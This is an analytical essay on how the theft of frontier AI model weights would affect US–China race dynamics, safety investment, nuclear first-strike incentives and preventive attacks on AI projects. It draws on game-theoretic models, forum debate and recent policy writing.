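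In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, likewise argues that every month of lead will matter for safety.

The leader could also use the time to negotiate. In the example, neither side can check a promise such as "we will spend half our computing power on safety", and developing ways to do so would take months. But a leader with a long lead might instead use it to seize power. The comment's author hopes that public pressure would prevent this if everyone knew what was happening, and is much more worried about a leader that works in secret.

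### When security comes too late

Another participant in the same discussion thought the timing of strong security mattered most. Suppose an American company, for commercial reasons, builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster. Its security is weak, and China steals the model immediately. The US government then secures the company. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research has already sped up, so the United States races towards AI much smarter than people to stay ahead. If the company had been secure from the start, the United States would have had a larger lead, a stronger negotiating position and probably more time.

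In this sequence, the theft speeds up the follower, and the new security then restores the full reward for winning. In the version of the RAND model with theft added, racing is worth 8 points to a country when theft is 50% likely, less than the 10 points it gives up by racing. If a government makes further theft impossible, racing is worth 16 points again.

Something like this could happen under Anthropic's own timeline. Its target date for major security improvements is July 2027, several months after the earliest date at which it thinks its systems could dramatically speed up research. A thief who struck between those dates might get a model that was very useful for research, shortly before the improvements made theft much harder.

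A sceptic in the discussion doubted that the second half of the sequence would ever happen. Almost everything built with modern computers is vulnerable to attack by states, and protecting a model's weights from them would be unprecedented. It would be especially hard if the model needed internet access or thousands of people could use it. If security never improves, the leader can't restore its lead for long by racing, because the follower will steal the next model too. The two participants therefore disagreed mainly about whether theft would stop, and less about how it affects incentives.

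### Why close rivals take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the size of a lead affects safety in a race to build AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams.

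If two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.8 and the lead is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%.

The leader stops at a safety level of 0.25 because the follower could profitably overtake it if it were any safer. At that level, letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the follower, so the follower has no reason to win with a safety level below 0.05. The leader is 0.2 more capable, so it can be 0.2 safer than that and still come first.

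In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes a state much more likely to win. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chances more. When luck mostly determines the winner, states have little reason to cut corners, however close they are.

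A race to build a new technology often becomes more decisive as it becomes clearer how to build it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take to build, and it greatly increased its spending. A stolen AI model could have a similar effect by showing the follower which approach works.

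Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states invest less in safety if the loser of the race can cause a disaster through carelessness too. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions, but its rival can still cause the disaster. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and enmity is 0.9, each invests 45% less in safety if the two states' precautions matter equally than if only the winner's matter. A theft makes this problem more likely because the thief is also running a powerful model.

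A narrower gap doesn't always increase the danger. In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize, a larger gap increases risk between bitter enemies and reduces it between milder rivals. The model also implies that a moderately hostile follower will hold back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, which theft could help it do. Some experimental evidence, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), suggests that the follower may be the more reckless side. A theft might therefore make the follower more careful and the leader less careful.

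### Whether it helps to see a rival's model

The sceptic in the forum discussion also thought that theft could calm a race by giving each side a better idea of what the other has. Suppose two countries are equally matched, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If falling far behind would be terrible, each will invest more. Each then sees the other investing more and responds again. If each could inspect the other's best model, they would know they were level and could stop increasing their investment.

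Governments can easily make such mistakes about AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't easily be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that would each stop if they knew the others had stopped. When they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first.

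The sceptic compared inspecting a model to counting a rival's nuclear warheads. The person who gave the two-step example replied that counting warheads doesn't give the inspector any, whereas a stolen model is both information and a working copy. Having more warheads does little to help a country build them faster, and beyond several thousand, extra warheads add almost nothing. A country that copied a powerful model and didn't use it to build a better one might fall far behind. The sceptic agreed that it would be frightening if more of the world's computing power ran the best AI researchers.

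The two countries could instead let each other query their models without handing over the weights. But a country could hide its best model or deliberately weaken the one it shows. Spies might be able to find out whether it had done so without copying anything.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information can increase the risk of disaster. The table uses their formulas to show this risk for two teams. Skill matters more than cutting corners when teams' capabilities can vary widely.

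| Enmity | Range of capability | Neither team's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Teams that know both capabilities take risks whenever the two are close, even if both teams are strong. This is why shared information is more dangerous in the first two rows. It reduces the danger in the third, where enmity is lower and cutting corners makes a large difference.

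When the model includes luck, shared information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, private information becomes safer once a performance lead of 0.1, a tenth of the range from no safety to full safety, gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

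Two cases from the Cold War illustrate how information about a rival can affect a race. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. A good look inside the Soviet programme might have prevented much of the alarm. In the case of Sputnik, information sped up the American programme. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed how far along the Soviet Union was. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

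Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. Neither model quite fits theft. Both assume that when information is shared, each side knows the other's capability, whereas a thief learns about the owner and the owner may learn nothing. Theft also narrows the gap. A follower might give up if a spy reported that the leader was far ahead, but stolen weights would remove much of that lead.

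### How the United States responded to alleged copying

No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so the closest evidence comes from distillation, which gives a follower less than stolen weights would. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also condemned the practice. By May, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on distillation.

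Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models sooner and skip prudent safety measures, and governments would be reluctant to regulate. It argues that stricter controls on chips and distillation could instead secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, giving democracies "breathing room" to set rules. In July, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, saying the practice could bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones.

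Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its argument needs support from elsewhere. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the company for stating such beliefs more confidently than the facts justify. The models of close races partly support the argument. But Anthropic's paper also calls for faster adoption and more exports of American AI, so the United States wouldn't necessarily use the extra time to be more cautious.

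The American response resembles the middle of the forum sequence, in which a government tightens security after a model has been copied. It is less clear that copying made American companies work faster, because they were already racing one another. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A rival that catches up by copying adds to that pressure, but nobody has measured how much. Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could speed up to beat a rival that isn't trying to win.

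### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes the explanation that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

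The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It did so less than two weeks after its stock market debut, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

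Better security slows the race at first because it takes staff and time away from training. It can speed the race up later, because a model that nobody can steal gives its owner more reason to race. The six-week delay is evidence of the initial slowdown, but it's unclear how much of the delay was due to security, because Anthropic was working on alignment at the same time.

The forum participant who described the stolen model had considered that a company with weak security might have to pause to fix it, but doubted this would happen in practice. Anthropic did delay the start of one training run. The participant also worried that a pause would come too early, before AI was advanced enough for it to be most useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for that reason, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong.

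The delay may barely affect the race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The group expects that doing this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and need its chips for later stages of training.

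Another commenter suggested that Anthropic could slow down because distillation had become harder and Chinese companies were falling behind. If the commenter is right, this supports the idea that a more secure lead makes caution easier. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei does say that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But Amodei's explanation for the delay doesn't mention distillation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

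Lifland doubts that any lead the United States could protect would be long enough to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

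## How stolen models change the incentive to strike first in a crisis

Stealing a frontier model does not immediately change a state's missiles or submarines. Under the rule p > F/S, the theft affects a decision to strike first only if it changes how much a state would lose by striking first (F), how much it would lose by being struck first (S), or how likely each side thinks an attack is (p). Most writers on AI and nuclear weapons examine the effects of a lead in AI, and few consider what happens when a rival copies the leader's model. The analysis of theft below is therefore mostly inferred from their work, and the values of F and S are illustrative.

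### Tools for attack

A state has to find a rival's submarines and missile trucks before it can destroy them. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) thinks that AI, combined with drones, hacked phones and sensors in space, can now track such targets. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe one way this could work. American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than analysts can read. A model that sorted through the data could greatly shrink the area where a missile truck might be hiding, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover it.

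A stolen model would give the follower the leader's skill at sorting data, but not its satellites or archives. The follower's F would fall only as far as its own sensors allowed. The leader might not notice the change, because a better way of reading data is much harder to see than a new fleet of satellites. Winter-Levy makes this point about American use of AI, and it applies even more to a thief, who has a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

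The follower would also get better at hacking. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown software flaw in 2024, and reports of such finds stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* describes how Mythos can link several flaws to take full control of a system.

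Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten the systems that control nuclear weapons, and the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time. An owner who found the intruder might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, so stolen hacking tools could raise p even if they never lowered F. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that Mythos will bring constant low-level conflict over military networks rather than a decisive cyber strike. That would still give governments more chances to mistake spying for the start of an attack.

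### Tools for defence and repair

The follower can use the same copy to find and fix flaws in its own networks. How much this helps depends on the organisation making the fixes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the balance between cyber attack and defence depends on what it costs to build and manage capable organisations, and that some actors find this much harder than others. Two states with the same model could therefore have very different levels of security, for instance if only one can install patches quickly across its armed forces.

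Submarines take much longer to replace than software. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders formally began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. If AI greatly speeds up weapons research, a state may find new weaknesses in its forces faster than it can fix them.

Some countermeasures are quick and need no advanced AI. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoy trucks, and Winter-Levy suggests playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. The follower could do all of this without stealing a model, so a stolen one would probably help its defences most by repairing networks and planning how to hide.

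### How one theft can have opposite effects

A state's F depends largely on how many enemy weapons would survive its attack. If the follower uses the stolen model to find the leader's forces, the follower's F falls. If it uses the model to protect its own forces, the leader's F rises.

Suppose both states have an S of 100 and start with an F of 95. The leader then builds a model that helps it find the follower's weapons, which lowers the leader's F to 60. The table shows how afraid of an attack each state would have to be before striking first made sense.

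| Situation | Leader's threshold | Follower's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader has the model | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Follower steals it and uses it to find targets | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Follower steals it and uses it to protect its forces | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both thefts make the two sides equal, but the first leaves both forces exposed and the second leaves both secure.

The difference matters a lot if the follower is the more frightened side. Suppose the follower puts the probability of being attacked at 0.7 and the leader puts it at 0.3. Before the theft, both wait. After a theft that helps the follower find targets, its estimate of 0.7 is above its new threshold of 0.6, so it does better by striking. A leader that realises this expects an attack and has reason to go first, although its own F and S haven't changed. If the follower had used the model for protection, both would still wait.

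In practice the follower would probably do some of each. The leader can also use its model to protect its own forces, which would push the follower's F back towards 95.

### When the weaker side fears losing its weapons

Leaving the leader with a one-sided advantage is dangerous too. A follower that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may use them while it still can. Suppose the leader's advantage raises the follower's S from 100 to 150, because an attack would leave the follower unable to retaliate or bargain. With F at 95, its threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.63. The follower probably also thinks an attack is more likely, because it knows the leader is more tempted to strike.

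A stolen model can relieve this pressure if it makes the follower's forces safe again, which returns S to 100 and the threshold to 0.95. But if the model only improves the follower's aim, F falls to 60 while S stays at 150, and the threshold drops to 0.4. Equality therefore helps if the model protects the weaker side's forces, but can make things worse if it threatens the stronger side's.

A frightened follower has options other than striking first, some of them dangerous. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects states that doubt their deterrents to rely more on launch on warning, firing before the enemy's warheads have landed. A false alarm could then start a war. Winter-Levy adds that a state might let lower-ranking commanders launch weapons, in case hackers cut them off from the capital. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions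 might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A theft that made the follower's forces more secure would reduce the need for these measures, and with it the risk of an accident.

### Studying the leader's own model

If the leader's armed forces rely on a model, a thief can experiment on a copy in private to learn what makes it fail. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are working to build AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). *America's Endangered AI* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) says attackers especially want national leaders to conclude that AI systems won't work as intended in a crisis.

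A leader that learned of the theft might lose confidence in its attack plans, which would raise its F and give it less reason to strike. Losing confidence in its warning systems would be more dangerous. If officers suspected that the follower had learned from the model how to hide missiles, they might no longer be reassured when the systems detected nothing, and p would rise.

If the leader didn't know about the theft, it would stay as confident as before and might start a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised it. Both sides might then go to war, each thinking it had a good chance of winning.

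The thief would also be unsure whether a trick that worked on the stolen copy would work on the real system, because the leader's forces would probably use a modified version of the model with extra checks. Testing the trick on the real system in advance could reveal it to the leader.

### A copy that loses its value

A stolen copy becomes less useful as the leader repairs its networks and builds better models. Bracken thinks no advantage in military technology lasts very long, because others copy it or come up with something better. In a crisis, the follower might therefore feel it has to use its advantage now or lose it.

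This pressure could be strong. Under the earlier version of the rule that includes V, the cost a state expects from peace, lowering F from 95 to 60 cuts the threshold from 0.90 to 0.20 for a follower that expects to fall behind. A follower that expects to steal the next model too has less to fear from waiting, so its threshold might be 0.60 instead. In a crisis, a single theft followed by much better security could therefore be more dangerous than a series of thefts.

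Earlier temporary advantages didn't lead to a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s. The Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike. The United States also didn't attack the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons. But the United States was the stronger side in both cases, whereas the thief here is the weaker side and might be more afraid of waiting.

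### Whether AI could make a disarming strike work

The examples so far assume that a model could lower F a lot. Suppose the attacker loses 10 if its strike disarms the enemy and 100 if the strike fails. To lower F from 95 to 60, the model would have to raise the chance of success from about 6% to 44%.

In Tan's formula, the gain a state needs for a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile, compared with keeping the peace, falls sharply as the chance of success rises. If carrying out the attack means a loss of 10 and failure adds a loss of 200, the gain from success has to be 220 when the chance of success is 50%, but only 33 when it is 90%. Experts disagree about how far AI could raise that chance.

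James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that a disarming strike would work because the attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps. Even if there were only 200 independent steps and each worked 99% of the time, all of them would succeed only 13% of the time. If each worked 99.9% of the time, all would succeed 82% of the time. AI might make the steps that reliable, but planners couldn't confirm it without a very large number of realistic tests. The defender could also keep adding decoys. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies couldn't reach them.

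Hacking wouldn't remove these difficulties. Fearon expects the damage to command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. Lalwani cites British submarines, which carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

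Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has prevented countries from being able to carry out a disarming strike, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. Large fleets of satellites could then search for submarines and missile trucks, and underwater drones could follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived. *Against racing to AGI* warns that autonomous weapons could attack command systems and nuclear weapons especially quickly.

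The numbers in Pimpale's article are too favourable to the attacker. In the example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so building defences is a losing strategy. AI then cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, which makes defence cheaper than attack. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

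Theft could also reverse the change. If the follower copied the model and used it to make missiles ten times cheaper, each missile would cost $100,000, against $1 million for an interceptor, and the original ratio would return. In Pimpale's argument, the danger comes from a large gap in AI, so a theft that closed the gap would reduce the danger.

A follower with too few chips and factories would get only part of this benefit. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that even nuclear states will eventually lose their power if they lack a comparable AI base.

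A strike doesn't have to be perfect to lower F. Winter-Levy says US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, and has aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do. But most academics in the field think even a few surviving weapons would deter an attack. If the policymakers are right, a model that only improved the odds could still make striking first more tempting.

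Fearon's argument is stronger for a crisis that comes soon after a theft. Satellites and interceptors take years to build, and rivals can see them being deployed and respond, so a newly stolen model could help only with quicker tasks, such as reading data and hacking. Over a longer period, the outcome depends on whether states can protect their forces as quickly as AI creates new threats to them. Winter-Levy thinks that the balance favours the defender, but that very rapid progress could open dangerous gaps.

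### When both sides can hack each other

Fearon expects better hacking to make both sides less confident that any complicated military operation would work. Commanders wouldn't know whether the enemy was inside their networks, or whether a failure was sabotage or an ordinary fault. If both sides were about equally good at hacking, this could be "a mild force for peace", because starting a war would be riskier.

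Under the rule, such doubts raise F for both sides. If they raised it from 60 to 75, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. Theft could therefore make a crisis slightly safer by making hacking ability more equal. It could also prevent the situation that worries Fearon more, in which one side can both find all the enemy's intrusions into its own networks and disable the enemy's communications. That combination could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while.

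The calming effect might not last. If both sides used the same model to clean up their networks, each might regain its confidence. Fearon leaves the overall effect open. The calming effect also depends on commanders knowing how vulnerable they are. A government that wrongly believed it had removed every intruder might be more willing to attack than before.

### What leaders believe about a first strike

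Fearon thinks a premeditated attack would be unlikely even if AI improved the odds of a disarming strike. He sees more risk in an intense crisis or the early stages of a war, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike.

In another chapter of the same volume, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it arrives or what it can do. Rendall and colleagues likewise think fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if that fear were unjustified.

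News of a theft could create such a fear. Suppose the leader's threshold is 60% and it estimates a 30% chance of attack. During the crisis, it discovers that the follower has copied its best model. It assumes that the follower can now find its submarines, and raises its estimate to 65%. Striking first now looks better to the leader, although the follower may have had no time to use the model and its F may still be 95.

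A mistaken belief could also make a crisis calmer, because a follower that wrongly thought the stolen model had made its forces safe would be less afraid of losing them. But a secret theft generally makes it harder for each side to judge the other. Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger on the way to AGI is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. An open release would give the follower the same weights without the shock of discovering a theft during a crisis.

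States can reduce the danger without knowing what their rivals have stolen. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whichever country reaches AGI first. If the leader's nuclear forces can survive an attack planned with its own best model, the follower's F stays high after a theft. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to move away from plans for immediate retaliation, which would give a government more time to find out whether a reported theft had made its forces vulnerable.

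## Preventive attack: war to stop a rival from getting ahead

In a preventive attack, a state goes to war even though it expects no attack, because it thinks it will be in a worse position later. Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq was preventive, because its leaders were afraid of what Iraq might do with a bomb years later. Its attack on Egypt in June 1967 was pre-emptive, because its leaders thought that war was about to come anyway. The difference can matter in law, as Karl Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A pre-emptive war may be legal, but a preventive one usually isn't.

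A preventive attack on an AI project could target data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models or the researchers. Mueller uses the term broadly, to cover hacking, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes, so Stuxnet would count. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of a wider conflict with the United States rather than to hold back a rival's AI.

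Preventive attack is neither crisis instability nor arms-race instability in the narrow Cold War sense. The attacker doesn't fear an imminent strike, and it tries to destroy what its rival is building instead of matching it. One state might bomb another's data centres even if both had secure nuclear forces and modest military budgets.

Many claims that theft "stabilizes" the rivalry are about V, the cost a state expects from peace in the longer version of the first-strike rule. A preventive attack makes sense when V is greater than F. A follower that expects to copy the leader's AGI has a lower V, so it has less reason to attack.

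### What makes a preventive attack tempting

The most detailed work on this danger comes from two RAND researchers. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked at three scenarios in which the race to AGI might lead to preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes the four variables in their framework:

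- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well a preventive attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that a stronger rival would make excessive demands.

A rough rule can combine them, although the rule and the numbers below are only illustrations and don't come from Burdette and Demelash. Let L be what a state would lose if its rival got far ahead and used the lead against it, and let h be the chance that the rival would use it that way. Let e be the amount by which an attack would lower the rival's chance of getting far ahead, and C the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. Attacking then makes sense if

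e × h × L > C.

Suppose L is 100. Hacking the rival's training run would lower its chance of getting far ahead by 20 percentage points, but the state would lose 5 by doing so. A missile strike on the rival's data centres would lower that chance by 60 points, but the state would lose 40. If the state also has a 60% chance of soon copying whatever the rival builds, and a copy would make the two level, the benefit of either attack falls by 60%.

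| Attack | Chance the rival would exploit its lead | Benefit without theft | Benefit with theft | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 50% | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Hacking | 90% | 18 | 7.2 | 5 |
| Missile strike | 50% | 30 | 12 | 40 |
| Missile strike | 90% | 54 | 21.6 | 40 |

If a state is almost sure its rival would exploit a lead, the prospect of theft removes the case for launching missiles but not for hacking. Mueller makes a related point about defence: making an attack less likely to succeed won't deter an attacker who has almost nothing to lose by trying, as is true of some attacks on AI projects. Theft may therefore do more to prevent a preventive war than to prevent sabotage.

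Leaders would have to estimate all of these quantities, and their beliefs about AGI would affect most of those estimates. According to the RAND paper, as Clark quotes it, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect rapid change and think whoever develops and adopts AGI first will keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

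Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Explaining to leaders how powerful AGI could be might make them more likely to attack, but not telling them seems reckless. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure about it. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

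Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely, but that a preventive war would more likely be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. These judgments are based on scenarios, since no state has ever had AGI. The low estimate is for war and doesn't extend to every kind of sabotage.

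This ranking of the two motives seems plausible to me. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a stronger rival before anyone knows what AGI can do, whereas a state that already has AGI knows more about what it would lose and may be able to use AGI in the attack.

Some people in the United States, which is ahead today, are also thinking about preventive attack. The analyst Jacob Stokes argues that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres before China reached AGI. Such strikes would aim to prevent a Chinese monopoly.

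### Why a follower might prefer to spy

Mueller thinks preventive action might look counterproductive to a fast follower, which needs the leader to finish the AGI it plans to copy. Sabotage could also end the follower's espionage, which gives it another reason to leave the project alone. If its hackers have secretly gained access to a laboratory's network and use it to corrupt a training run, the laboratory will probably investigate and might find out how they got in. If they only copy files, they may be able to stay and copy the next model as well.

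The argument is weaker if the follower can't do much with a copy. A state with too few chips might steal AGI and still fall far behind, so it would have more reason to attack the leader's data centres. This is why the computing gap between China and the United States matters. In the table, a 60% chance of theft cut the benefit of attacking by 60% only on the assumption that a copy would make the two sides level. If a copy closed half the gap, the benefit would fall by 30%, and a missile strike would be worth 37.8 to the most fearful state, slightly below the break-even value of 40.

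A follower could also overestimate its ability to steal. It might leave the leader's project alone for years, then discover that the leader's security had improved and that it had little time left to try anything else. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that strategic desperation drove into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI could plausibly feel a similar desperation. An improvement in the leader's security could bring on that desperation suddenly.

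### When the leader has been robbed

Mueller notes that preventive attack could appeal to a state that already has AGI and wants to keep it to itself. A theft would give that state a more urgent reason to attack.

Suppose the United States has AGI and China has a 10% chance of catching up within a year. An attack could lower that chance by at most 10 percentage points. If China then steals the model, its chance of catching up rises to 80%. Attacking the data centres it needs to run the model might lower this to 50%, a reduction of 30 points. If L is 100 and h is 0.5, the benefit of attacking is at most 5 before the theft and 15 after it. If the attack would also cause the United States losses of 10, it makes sense only after the theft.

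Burdette and Demelash consider the leader's motive for attacking a more likely cause of war than the follower's. If they are right, the claim that theft makes preventive war less likely is weaker, because the prospect of theft reduces the follower's motive but an actual theft increases the leader's. The overall effect could still go either way, since it also depends on how likely theft is and how much each side would lose.

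The leader would have trouble undoing the theft, because the thief could hide copies of the weights almost anywhere. But running them on a large scale takes a data centre, which is hard to hide, so the leader would probably target the thief's computing power. If the thief rented computing power abroad, the leader would have to attack a third country or persuade the cloud company to cut the thief off. Persuasion would be much safer and might make an attack unnecessary.

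A leader whose model has been stolen might also feel pressure to act quickly, because the thief could use the model to patch its own networks and make sabotage harder within months. But the leader might not discover the theft until the thief had already done this. It would also need to be confident about who the thief was. Stopping one stolen copy would be worth less if the leader expected to be robbed again.

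The United States has responded to alleged distillation with measures well short of an attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state loses less from distillation than from theft, and no state yet has an AGI monopoly to defend. A nuclear-armed thief could retaliate severely against an open attack, so covert sabotage seems a more likely response than a missile strike.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

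In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of preventive sabotage to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's rush to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and gain the power to dominate everyone else. In either case other states would want to stop the project, and the paper argues that they could do so fairly easily, by secretly degrading a training run or, in the extreme case, bombing the data centre. A state that understood this would see little point in trying to dominate the others, because they would sabotage the attempt.

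Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, so it is a forecast as well as a proposal. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarizes the forecast as countries forcibly stopping rivals from racing to superintelligence, through cyberattacks or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. This forecast is hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of war, unless most of the sabotage stays limited.

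MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state has to act. A state with secure missile submarines can wait until it is sure it has been attacked, because it can still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. Suppose the state thinks the rival will finish in 3 to 12 months, and its own sabotage would take two months. To be safe, it has to start within a month, although the rival may be almost a year from success. If both sides reason this way, each will be ready to sabotage the other on little evidence.

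The threat of sabotage could also lead to pre-emption. Mueller notes that a state trying to protect its AI might strike the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. MAIM could thus turn a slow contest over AI into a crisis in which each side fears the other's next move.

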